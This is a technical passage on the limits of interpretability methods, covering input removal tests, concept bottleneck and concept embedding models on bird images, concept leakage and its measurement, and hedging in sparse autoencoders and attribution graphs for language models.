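One objection to these tests is that every kind of removal creates an input the model was not built for, so its response is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary pictures. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) describes this as a major concern about tests that alter the input without retraining the model. The objection is strongest for a convolutional network shown pictures with black squares, and weaker for Jain and colleagues' transformer, whose behaviour hardly changed after training with missing patches.

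Training a model on incomplete images means that blank patches are no longer unlike its training data. A method called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) retrains models this way to test explanations. But the retrained model may have learned to rely on the background because the main object was often missing, in which case its explanation would not apply to the original model. Jain and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid retraining where possible.

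Sampling replacements that fit the rest of the picture leaves the model unchanged but makes the explanation depend on the data, as with observational Shapley values. Suppose a classifier recognizes ducks only by their heads. If someone removes the head, a good generative model will use the body and the water to paint it back in. The prediction stays the same, so the head seems unimportant, although the classifier uses nothing else. Covert and colleagues still favour this kind of removal because, they argue, it is the only one consistent with the rules of probability.

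MCal is a compromise between these approaches. It keeps the original network but adds a correction, which is trained to estimate from an incomplete picture what the network would have predicted for the complete one. That estimate depends on which pictures are common in the correction's training data, so an explanation of the corrected model reflects both the original network and those data.

A black square may be the right test for someone who wants to know how a camera system will respond to a sticker on its lens. For most other purposes, the user should at least repeat the explanation with a second fill colour. A single map of important patches looks equally convincing whether or not it reflects missingness bias, but large differences between two maps would show that the choice of fill colour affects the explanation.

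## Bird species predicted from a fraction of the named attributes

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and others set out in their current form in 2020, first predict named attributes from a photograph, such as white wings or brown upperparts, and then predict the species from those attributes. The named attributes can distinguish a wing's colour from its shape, whereas even an accurate map of important patches doesn't show which of the two a classifier responded to.

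Researchers often test these models on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 yes-or-no attributes. In the standard version, all birds of a species have the same attribute labels, because the researchers who prepared it took a majority vote over the individual annotations. Some networks identify species almost as well when most of the 112 attributes are withheld. The remaining attributes may be sufficient, or the network's values for them may also encode information about the missing ones, which researchers call leakage.

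### Hard, soft, hybrid and embedding models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. An encoder $g$ turns an image $x$ into predicted attributes $\hat c=g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ turns these into a species. Developers who train both parts together minimise

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{species}}\bigl(y,f(\hat c)\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{attributes}}(c,\hat c),$$

where $y$ is the true species and $c$ the true attributes. The first term penalizes wrong species and the second penalizes wrong attributes. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the concept supervision. If it is zero, nothing ties the bottleneck to the attributes and the network is an ordinary black box.

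The variants differ in what the label predictor receives. A hard bottleneck gives it only a 0 or a 1 for each attribute, while a soft one gives it a probability. Since 0.7 and 0.95 both mean that the bird probably has white wings, the exact figure can carry other information. A hybrid model adds unnamed units, which training can use for anything that helps to identify the species.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed a further variant that represents each attribute by a list of numbers, called an embedding. For attribute $i$, the network calculates two lists from the image, $\hat c_i^{+}$ for the attribute being present and $\hat c_i^{-}$ for its being absent. It also estimates the probability $\hat p_i$ that the attribute is present, and the label predictor receives the blend

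$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,\hat c_i^{+}+(1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}.$$

If the network assigns a 90% probability to the wings being white, the blend consists mostly of the first list. Both lists depend on the whole image, so two white-winged birds of different species can have quite different lists.

The table shows the accuracy of each variant on CUB when all 112 attributes were available.

| Model | What the label predictor receives | Species accuracy |
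|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 112 values of 0 or 1 | 67.1% |
| Soft bottleneck | 112 probabilities | 73.0% |
| Hybrid | 112 probabilities and 1,680 unnamed numbers | 70.7% |
| Concept embedding | 112 lists of 16 numbers | 77.1% |
| Black box | 1,792 unnamed numbers | 73.4% |

These are averages over five training runs. The hybrid's accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 78%.

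### Training with a random subset of attributes

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then gave the networks labels for only a random subset of the 112 attributes during training. They drew five subsets of each size and averaged the results. The embedding and hybrid models lost little accuracy in identifying species or in predicting the attributes they were given. The hard and soft bottlenecks clearly got worse.

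The paper only plots this comparison, but it gives numbers for a related experiment with 28 attributes, a quarter of the total. The embedding model identified 76.8% of species correctly, compared with 77.1% when it had all 112 attributes. The hybrid reached 77.2%. Both models predicted about 95% of the 28 attributes correctly.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that developers could save much of the cost of labelling attributes. That is fair if the aim is accuracy, but the result is weak evidence that the 28 attributes explain the prediction. With 28 attributes, the hybrid's label predictor receives 28 probabilities and 420 unnamed numbers. With only the unnamed numbers, the hybrid would be a black box, and the black box in the table was right 73.4% of the time. There is therefore little reason to expect the hybrid's accuracy to fall as attributes are removed. Like LIME's flat error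 curve on handwritten digits, its accuracy does not show whether the available features contributed to the predictions.

The embedding model has no unnamed units, but it uses 16 numbers for each attribute, while a soft bottleneck uses one. Training requires only that the two lists for an attribute together be enough to predict whether it is present, so the lists can also hold other information about the species.

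In a further experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used logistic regression to predict the 84 withheld attributes from the numbers in the bottleneck of the networks trained on 28 attributes. The predictions were 94.3% correct for the embedding model and 91.8% for the hybrid. The researchers take this as evidence that the embeddings are more interpretable, but it also means that numbers labelled with 28 names contained a lot of information about 84 other attributes.

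Some of that information may be legitimate, since a bird's attributes are correlated. The percentages are also hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the more common value. If one bird in twenty has an attribute, always answering "no" is right 95% of the time.

### Correcting an attribute by hand

One reason to use named attributes is that a person can correct them. If the network predicts that a bird has brown wings but an expert sees that they are white, the expert changes the value and the label predictor recalculates the species. In the embedding model, the expert sets $\hat p_i$ to 1 or 0, so that only one of the two lists remains.

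Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing randomly chosen attribute predictions with the true values. The soft and embedding models improved as the number of corrections grew. The hybrid's accuracy hardly changed, and after several corrections even the plain bottlenecks were more accurate. Setting attributes to deliberately wrong values hardly affected the hybrid either. It evidently identified birds mainly through its unnamed units, although it had all 112 attributes in this test. An expert who corrected its attributes would therefore edit an explanation that had little to do with the prediction.

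The embedding model responded well to corrections partly because its label predictor had learned to handle them during training. For each attribute, the training software replaced the predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time. Without this step, corrections helped much less.

But an embedding may represent more than its attribute even when the model responds well to corrections. When an expert sets "white wings" to "yes", the label predictor receives an embedding that the network calculated from the photograph, which may already contain information about the species. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found that on CUB the embedding for the correct state of an attribute contained more information about the species than the embedding for the wrong state. They call this alignment leakage, and it was strongest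 in models trained with many simulated corrections. A correction can then improve accuracy by selecting the more informative embedding, even if wing colour is irrelevant.

The embedding model also lost little accuracy when given a few wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because the "incorrect" embeddings still carry useful information about the species. This makes the model more robust to human mistakes, but it also supports the view that the embeddings contain more than the attributes they are named after.

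With only 28 attributes on the list, an expert who notices that the network has misjudged the shape of the bill cannot correct the mistake if bill shape is not one of them.

### A model that learns in stages with half its concepts masked

Labelling attributes by hand is expensive, so some newer models obtain them automatically. *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns new classes in stages without keeping the old images. The language model GPT-3 suggests concepts for each class, and SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores how well each image matches each concept. The network learns to reproduce these scores and predicts the class from a weighted sum of them, with most weights set to zero.

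Javadi and colleagues masked a random share of the concepts and trained the model on the rest. They measured accuracy, averaged over the learning stages, on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes).

| Share of concepts available | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.8% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 68.4% | 48.0% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 47.5% |
| 25% | 65.5% | 46.5% |

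Accuracy declines gradually, but this may be due more to the number of concepts than to their meaning. The full list for CIFAR-100 has 872 concepts, so a quarter of it is still about 218. The network calculates every concept score as a weighted sum of the same 512 numbers, which an image classifier called ResNet-18 extracts from the photograph. A few hundred different weighted sums can preserve much of the information in those numbers, whatever the concepts are called. One could test this by replacing the 218 concepts with 218 random weighted sums and measuring how much accuracy falls.

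For CUB, the masking test consists of one example, the tree swallow. With all concepts available, the model's weights for this species included a blue head and a small, forked tail. Masking half of the concepts removed both, and the model used "blue eyes" and "small, rounded body" instead. Javadi and colleagues describe the substitutes as semantically related and conclude that the model remains interpretable with half its concepts.

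But tree swallows have dark eyes. The unit called "blue eyes" probably responds to the blue feathers around the eye, or to blue birds in general. Its name is therefore misleading, even though the weight correctly describes the calculation. This resembles the omitted-variable bias in the linear example, where a related feature absorbed the weight of the missing one. A birdwatcher would notice the mistake, but few people could if the model classified something less familiar. Accuracy figures would not reveal it either, because the model loses only about a percentage point of accuracy when half the concepts are missing.

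### A missing concept inside the values of two others

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage in a toy problem small enough to calculate by hand. It has three independent concepts, each true half the time, and the label is "yes" if at least two are true. The network receives seven numbers from which it can compute the concepts.

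Suppose only the first two concepts are available. If both are true, the label must be "yes", and if both are false, it must be "no". If they differ, the label depends entirely on the third concept, so one can only guess. They differ half the time, so the best possible accuracy is $0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75$.

Mahinpei and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting as half. Half of the "yes" cases have both concepts true and outrank every "no" case. The other half have one true concept. They outrank the half of the "no" cases in which both concepts are false and tie with the rest. The best possible AUC is therefore

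$$0.5\times1+0.5\times(0.5+0.5\times0.5)=0.875.$$

A network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached exactly this figure. A soft bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999.

The network stayed accurate when the third concept was withheld, which it could do only by passing that concept on through the units for the other two. For example, the first unit might output 0.95 if the first and third concepts are both true and 0.7 if only the first is. Anyone reading the explanation would take both values to mean that the first concept is true, while the label predictor could tell the two cases apart. Each of the two units predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The concepts were independent, so a unit that encoded only its own concept would have scored 0.5. Withholding the third concept also made the first appear more important to the label than it was.

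Leakage can occur even when the two parts of the network are trained separately. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained an encoder to recognize whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They then froze the encoder and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones, using data with no 4s or 5s. The true answer to both of the encoder's questions was therefore always "no" and contained no information about the label. The label predictor should have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69% because the encoder's probabilities reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which helped to separate odd from even.

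The concepts in Javadi and colleagues' model are also graded scores that the network learns before the final classifier. Parisini and colleagues warn that such models can leak in the same way.

### How to measure leakage

The accuracy of the predicted attributes is a poor test for leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft bottlenecks on computer-generated pictures of simple objects, one with $\lambda=0.1$ and one with $\lambda=0.01$. Both predicted every attribute and every class correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted attribute values with the true ones, the first model still predicted every class correctly, but the second model's accuracy fell to about 33%. Its label predictor had relied on small differences between values that all counted as "yes", and those differences disappeared when every "yes" became exactly 1.

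This fall in accuracy is itself a measure of leakage, but it does not show which concepts are affected. Parisini and colleagues therefore measure leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

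where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before one knows anything else. The score is positive if the predicted value of a concept reveals more about the label than its true value does.

In Mahinpei and colleagues' toy problem, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. If the first concept is true, the label is "yes" with a probability of 75%, so the concept's true value provides 0.19 bits of information about the label. Suppose the network's value for the first concept also reveals the third concept exactly. The network's value then determines the label in half of the cases and leaves it at even odds in the other half, so it provides 0.5 bits. The leakage score is $0.5-0.19=0.31$.

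A second score, interconcept leakage, measures whether the predicted values of two concepts reveal more about each other than the true values do. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if both scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same.

The leakage scores were checked on soft bottlenecks trained with different levels of supervision and on models that pass on unbounded numbers instead of probabilities. On CUB, the loss of accuracy after correcting every concept had a correlation of 0.72 with concepts-task leakage and 0.67 with interconcept leakage, compared with 0.44 for an earlier measure. On photographs of skin lesions, the correlations for the two leakage scores were only 0.49 and 0.41. Both scores were close to zero for hard bottlenecks, as they should be, because the encoder never receives the label during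 training.

The concepts-task score is calculated for one concept at a time, so it can miss information spread over several. A network could encode a missing attribute in two units that reveal it only together, like the factors in the earlier product example, and neither unit's score would rise. Poor predictions can also mask leakage. If a unit loses 0.1 bits because it often mispredicts its attribute and gains 0.1 bits from leaked information, its score is zero. The calculation also requires the true attributes of many birds, so someone who receives a single explanation cannot do it.

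### Weak and strong supervision with 22 attributes

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to study the effect of missing attributes. They kept 22 of the 112 CUB attributes and trained soft bottlenecks with weak, intermediate and strong concept supervision. They did the same with four other datasets. Before training on images, they measured how well a classifier could predict the label from the true concept values. On CUB, it identified every species correctly with all 112 attributes and was right 83.6% of the time with the 22.

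Withholding concepts made almost no difference to the accuracy of the image models when supervision was weak, but reduced it when supervision was strong. The same concepts were missing in both cases, so the remaining concepts alone cannot explain why accuracy barely changed under weak supervision. In 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and supervision, the models leaked more when concepts were missing. Strong supervision reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

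Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave the attribute term five times the weight of the species term, which left less room for leakage and helps to explain why the soft bottleneck lost accuracy in their test. With weaker attribute supervision, its curve might have been almost as flat as those of the other models.

Stronger supervision affects embeddings differently. Parisini and colleagues found that it made each attribute's list of numbers a better guide to that attribute, but also to the other attributes. Across the embedding models they trained, accuracy on the final task rose with the amount of information the lists contained about the label, but had no clear relationship to how accurately the models predicted the concepts.

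### What a completeness score can show

One way to judge a set of concepts is to ask how much of a model's accuracy it can account for. Chih-Kuan Yeh and others proposed a completeness score for this in 2020. It is roughly

$$\eta=\frac{a_{\text{concepts}}-a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{model}}-a_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $a_{\text{model}}$ is the accuracy of the model, $a_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy that a classifier can reach from the concept values alone, and $a_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the concept values are sufficient to match the model, and a score of 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

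The score depends on whether the concept values are true or predicted. In the toy problem, a model given the true values of two concepts can reach 75% accuracy. Chance is 50% and a perfect model reaches 100%, so the score is $(75-50)/(100-50)=0.5$. The soft bottleneck's predicted values for the same two concepts would give a score close to 1, because they also contain information about the third. A high score based on predicted values may therefore result from leakage.

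On CUB, the embedding model with 28 attributes would score 1.05 relative to the black box because it was slightly more accurate. Taken at face value, this would mean that a quarter of the attributes form a more than complete set. The 22 attributes in Parisini and colleagues' study score 0.84 when their true values are used, relative to a classifier that has all 112 attributes.

Using the true values measures the concepts more fairly, but a high score doesn't rule out leakage in a particular network. The concepts in the computer-generated pictures were complete by this standard, but the weakly supervised model leaked so much that its accuracy fell to 33% when it received the true values.

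A high completeness score also does not show that the concepts mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues defined random yes-or-no concepts by dividing digit images along arbitrary lines. A modest number of these meaningless concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images. With enough of them, one could get a high score and still be unable to explain any prediction.

### Robustness or concealment

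A flat accuracy curve can reasonably be read as robustness. In the ideal case, eight yes-or-no attributes are enough to tell 200 species apart, because eight answers allow $2^8=256$ combinations. CUB has 112 attributes, so many must be redundant. The true values of 22 attributes identify 83.6% of birds, more than any image model in the table achieved with all 112. A network with a few dozen attributes could in principle keep its accuracy without any leakage if it recognized those attributes well enough.

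Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *ReCBM*, where they looked for the smallest set of attributes that would identify each species. They found a sufficient set for 166 of the 200 species, with an average of 8.4 attributes. Given the true values of these attributes, their model distinguished the species from all others with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, the average of its accuracy on birds of that species and on other birds. However, each species makes up only about one bird in 200, so if the model were 97.4% accurate on both groups, it would wrongly pick out about five other birds for every correct one.

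But redundancy does not explain the rest of the evidence. If the remaining attributes were sufficient, accuracy should also have stayed level under strong supervision, and correcting the hybrid's attributes should have changed its predictions. In hybrids, accuracy almost certainly stayed level because of the unnamed units. In embeddings and weakly supervised soft bottlenecks, leakage is probably much of the reason, although redundancy makes the true loss smaller than the number of missing attributes suggests.

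A developer can separate the two explanations by rounding every predicted attribute to 0 or 1 and retraining only the label predictor. If accuracy stays the same, the attributes were probably sufficient. If it falls, the network was relying on the exact values. For an embedding model, the developer would replace each list of numbers with a single yes or no. Neither Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues nor Javadi and colleagues report such a test for their models with missing attributes.

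The reader of an explanation sees 28 plausible attributes, about 95% of them correct, and a species that is usually right. They cannot tell from the list that there were another 84 attributes.

### Giving the missing information its own channel

Hard bottlenecks prevent most leakage, so missing attributes show up as lower accuracy. This is useful when the main concern is a faithful explanation. On CUB, however, a hard bottleneck was about six percentage points less accurate than a soft one even when all attributes were available.

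A less demanding approach is to give the missing information a separate channel, so that the named attributes can keep their meaning. The hybrid model does this with its unnamed units. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on their toy problem by adding an unlabeled third unit to the two named ones. They hoped it would learn the missing concept, but it did so only in some training runs. Its average AUC for predicting that concept was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs. Sometimes it also contained information about the two named concepts, and the named units continued to leak.

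Forcing the units to be uncorrelated did not solve the problem either, because uncorrelated units can still depend on each other. In another experiment with digits, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict every concept from every part of a decorrelated bottleneck.

An extra channel also needs a limit, such as the dropout or the penalty in the earlier side-channel experiments. Developers could then report how far accuracy falls without the channel. Of the remedies considered here, this comes closest to showing readers that the named attributes are incomplete. The drop in accuracy would probably understate the problem, since some of the missing information may still pass through the named units. Parisini and colleagues note that no general method exists for interpreting the unnamed units, a task similar to naming the features that language models learn without labels.

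### Rebuilding missing attributes from related ones

Sui and colleagues instead estimate missing attributes from the others. For each pair of attributes, their model, ReCBM, stores how strongly the two tend to occur together, how strongly one implies the other, and how strongly they exclude each other. It also estimates the uncertainty of each attribute and gives reliable attributes more influence than doubtful ones.

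For a missing attribute $j$, the model adds up the evidence that it is present, $E_j^+$, and the evidence that it is absent, $E_j^-$. It then calculates

$$q_j=\frac{E_j^+}{E_j^++E_j^-},\qquad g_j=\frac{E_j^++E_j^-}{E_j^++E_j^-+1}.$$

The proposal $q_j$ is the probability estimated from the related attributes, and $g_j$ controls how much weight it gets. Suppose nobody knows whether a bird has a forked tail. One attribute that often occurs with forked tails has a probability of 0.9 and a relation strength of 0.8, and another has a probability of 0.2 and a strength of 0.4. If both are fully reliable, the evidence for a forked tail is $0.8\times0.9+0.4\times0.2=0.8$ and the evidence against it is $0.8\times0.1+0.4\times0.8=0.4$. The proposal is 0.67, with a strength of 0.55. The model moves its estimate part of the way from 0.5 towards 0.67 and repeats the process, ten times for CUB.

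Sui and colleagues tested this by setting a growing share of the predicted attributes to 0.5 and marking them as unknown. They averaged the results over all shares from 0% to 100% and over three datasets: CUB, images of white blood cells and an artificial dataset. Rebuilding the attributes improved the explanation more than the prediction. ReCBM's attributes were 86.6% correct, compared with 64.7% for the best of the other models, while accuracy on the final label rose from 70.5% to 73.7%. On the blood cells, with half of the attributes missing, a version of ReCBM without relations still identified 91.8% of cells correctly, and the full version identified 95.3%.

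The method also makes correction easier. A person who suspects that an attribute is wrong can mark it as unreliable without knowing the right value, and the model replaces it with an estimate based on the other attributes. Both the attributes and the final predictions improved as the researchers marked more of the wrong values.

But a rebuilt attribute, like any imputed value, is only a guess based on typical cases. If a swallow had lost its outer tail feathers, a model that inferred the tail from the rest of the bird would still give it a forked one. An explanation should therefore distinguish observed attributes from inferred ones. ReCBM also passes on probabilities and trains its encoder and label predictor together in the first stage, conditions that allow leakage. Sui and colleagues' main tests measure recovery and accuracy, so they cannot show whether the rebuilt attributes carry hidden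 information.

ReCBM can rebuild only attributes that had labels during training, because it learns the relations from those labels. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' test, the withheld attributes had no labels at all, so ReCBM could not have rebuilt them. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to check first whether any classifier can predict the answer from the true concepts. If none can, and no further labels are available, they recommend concluding that the data do not support a concept-based model for that task.

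## Language models explained with too few learned features

The check that Parisini and colleagues recommend requires a list of true concepts, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Researchers therefore train a second network, most commonly a sparse autoencoder, to find features in the model's internal activity, and then try to name them. The autoencoder's list of features is always incomplete, and when it has too few units, the features it learns can be mixtures of several concepts.

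### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents a token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. According to the leading hypothesis, the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and it fits in more concepts than there are numbers by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

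A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It encodes an activation $a$ and then reconstructs it:

$$h=\sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)+c\bigr),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,h+b.$$

The list $h$ has one number for each of the autoencoder's units, of which there are often tens of thousands. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero, so that perhaps 50 units are active for any one token. Each unit has its own direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat a$ is the sum of the active units' directions, each multiplied by its number in $h$, plus a fixed bias $b$. Training minimises

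$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\,S(h),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction loss and the second penalizes activity. Some designs omit the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest numbers. To name a unit, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly.

Autoencoders never reconstruct a model's activations perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this research, reports that autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation in its activations unexplained. Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing. In a test the review describes, Korznikov and others built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Two standard types of autoencoder with 3,200 units explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all common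 ones. The best type recovered 43%.

Plausible names for an autoencoder's units don't prove that it succeeded, either. Korznikov and others also froze part of an autoencoder's weights at random values and trained the rest on a real language model. Descriptions of its units predicted their activity with a score of 0.87, close to the 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

### One unit for two features

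Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with too few units blends correlated features, although it could in principle represent some features correctly and ignore the others. They call this hedging because the unit reconstructs several features imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

A small example shows why training favours the blend. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. Half the time the activation is $f_1$ alone, and half the time it is $f_1+f_2$. The autoencoder has a single unit and no bias, and it reconstructs an activation by projecting it onto the unit's direction, $u=\cos\theta\,f_1+\sin\theta\,f_2$. The average energy (squared length) that it captures is

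$$\tfrac12\cos^2\theta+\tfrac12(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2,$$

out of a total of $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times2=1.5$. If the unit represents $f_1$ correctly, $\theta$ is zero and it captures 1 out of 1.5, or 67%. The maximum is at $\tan2\theta=2$, which gives an angle of about 32 degrees and captures 87%. The blend makes the squared error for $f_1$ alone rise from 0 to 0.28, but the error for $f_1+f_2$ falls from 1 to 0.11.

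The blended unit's activation is 0.85 when $f_1$ occurs alone and 1.38 when both features occur. Someone who names the unit from the texts that activate it most will therefore see only texts that contain both features.

In this example $f_1$ is always present, so a bias could supply it and the unit could represent $f_2$ instead. Real features are absent most of the time. Adding inputs that contain neither feature would make the bias a poor solution without changing the angle or the percentages above, because the projection of zero is zero.

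### Four toy models

Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with one unit, this time with a bias, on activations made from two perpendicular features. They varied how often $f_2$ occurred with and without $f_1$.

| Relation between the features | Chance of $f_2$ with $f_1$ | Chance of $f_2$ without $f_1$ | What the unit learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | $f_1$ only |
| Nested ($f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$) | 0.2 | 0 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ |
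| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, if the penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

A short calculation explains the pattern. If the unit switches on exactly when $f_1$ occurs, least squares sets its direction to the average activation with $f_1$ minus the average without it:

$$f_1+\bigl[P(f_2\mid f_1)-P(f_2\mid\text{not }f_1)\bigr]\,f_2.$$

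The term in square brackets is the slope from regressing $f_2$ on $f_1$, so hedging is a form of omitted-variable bias. In the independent case the term is zero, and the bias absorbs the average amount of $f_2$. Chanin and colleagues found this component in the bias, with a value of 0.2. In the nested case the term is 0.2, but the component they found was about a quarter the size of the $f_1$ component. It is larger than the term predicts because the unit can also respond slightly more strongly when $f_2$ is present. The projection method from the earlier example accounts for this and gives 0.24.

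A stronger sparsity penalty helped only when the correlation was positive. In that case, a unit that includes some $f_2$ also activates when $f_2$ occurs alone, and the penalty discourages this extra activity. Blending causes no extra activity if $f_2$ never occurs alone or the unit contains a negative amount of it.

To confirm that the reconstruction loss caused the blending, Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for a range of blends of two nested features. The loss was always lowest between $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$, with or without a sparsity penalty. When they gave the autoencoder a second unit, it learned both correlated features exactly, so correlation alone did not cause the blending.

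*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that correlated features also mix if too few units may be active at once. In a model with five features, of which two were active on average, they mixed when only 1.8 active units were allowed. The mixing was positive for positive correlations, negative for negative ones, and absent without correlation. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyzes nested features mathematically. If an optimal autoencoder has a feature for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" feature must absorb part of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

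### Hedging in real language models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If a unit has absorbed part of a missing feature, it should give that part up once the feature gets its own unit. They trained an autoencoder, made a copy with 64 additional units, and continued to train both versions on the same text. For each original unit $i$, they calculated the difference $\delta_i$ between its directions in the two versions and measured how much of it lay along the new units:

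$$h=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Bigl(\|\mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i,\text{new units})\|-\|\mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i,\text{random directions})\|\Bigr).$$

Here $L$ is the number of original units and $h$ is the "hedging degree". A score above zero means the units changed more along the new directions than along random ones.

In tests of autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 units on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, an open model from Meta, the hedging degree fell as the number of units grew but never reached zero. It was much higher with 4,096 units or fewer. The choice of layer made little difference.

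In one experiment, researchers added a single unit to an autoencoder that had 8,192. The new unit responded to style sheets in the code of web pages. The existing unit that lost the largest component along the new unit's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets. Before the addition, a label such as "the rel attribute" would have described that existing unit only roughly.

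The fall in scores as autoencoders get wider fits the toy models well, but the small scores that remain in wide autoencoders are weaker evidence of hedging. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The new units and any random drift during training will both tend to follow the high-variance directions, so they may overlap more than random directions would, even without hedging. Chanin and colleagues also suspect that hedging explains why autoencoders often do worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts, but this is unproven.

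### Balancing hedging against absorption

Adding units reduces hedging but worsens another problem, called absorption. A unit for American cities may stop responding to New York once New York has its own unit, because training favors fewer active units. The general feature then has gaps that its label does not show.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring the first few units to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This forces the general units to keep responding to every case. But each small group still hedges, because it is effectively an autoencoder with too few units.

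Absorption adds a negative amount of the specific feature to the general unit's encoder, and hedging adds a positive amount. Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed making the two cancel by giving each group $m$ its own weight $\beta_m$ in the training objective:

$$\sum_m\beta_m\bigl(\|a-\hat a_m\|^2+\lambda S_m\bigr).$$

In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group recovered the features almost perfectly. When the specific features occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the general feature's cases, no single weight worked for all three. Even the best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest feature and slight hedging of the most common.

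Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with five nested groups, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These autoencoders did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders at detecting concepts with few units, at avoiding unnecessary splits of a feature, and on a test of whether removing units affects only the intended concept. A similar removal test favoured higher weights on the inner groups, and they could not explain why. In a 2026 audit described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Chanin recommended against using either removal test, partly because one of them ranked a set of perfectly correct features below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. The proposed fix is promising, but the evidence for it is limited to a few benchmarks on one small model.

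### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Even if every list of features is incomplete, an explanation can include an entry for what is missing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adds such an entry to attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the model's next token.

The method uses a relative of the autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The transcoder learns features that predict the MLPs' outputs. Each feature takes the activation at one layer as input and can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

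Replacing the MLPs with their predicted outputs gives a model made of features, but a poor copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token in only 50% of test cases. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy cases, in which the original was very confident. To explain a particular prompt, they therefore make two adjustments:

1. They fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model.
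2. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the MLP's actual output and the predicted one.

The adjusted copy now reproduces the original's output exactly. In the graph, each difference appears as an error node. It can influence other nodes, but nothing leads into it, so a reader cannot trace it any further back. In Ameisen and colleagues' phrase, error nodes "pop out of nowhere". The graph also contains nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

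$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight that connects them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is simply the sum of its incoming arrows. The error nodes are part of that sum, so they play the same role as the shortfall in a list of Shapley values with one feature excluded.

### Completeness and replacement scores

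Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the arrows' weights, scaled so that the weights into each node add up to 1.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. If $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, and $I_t$ is the node's influence on the output, then

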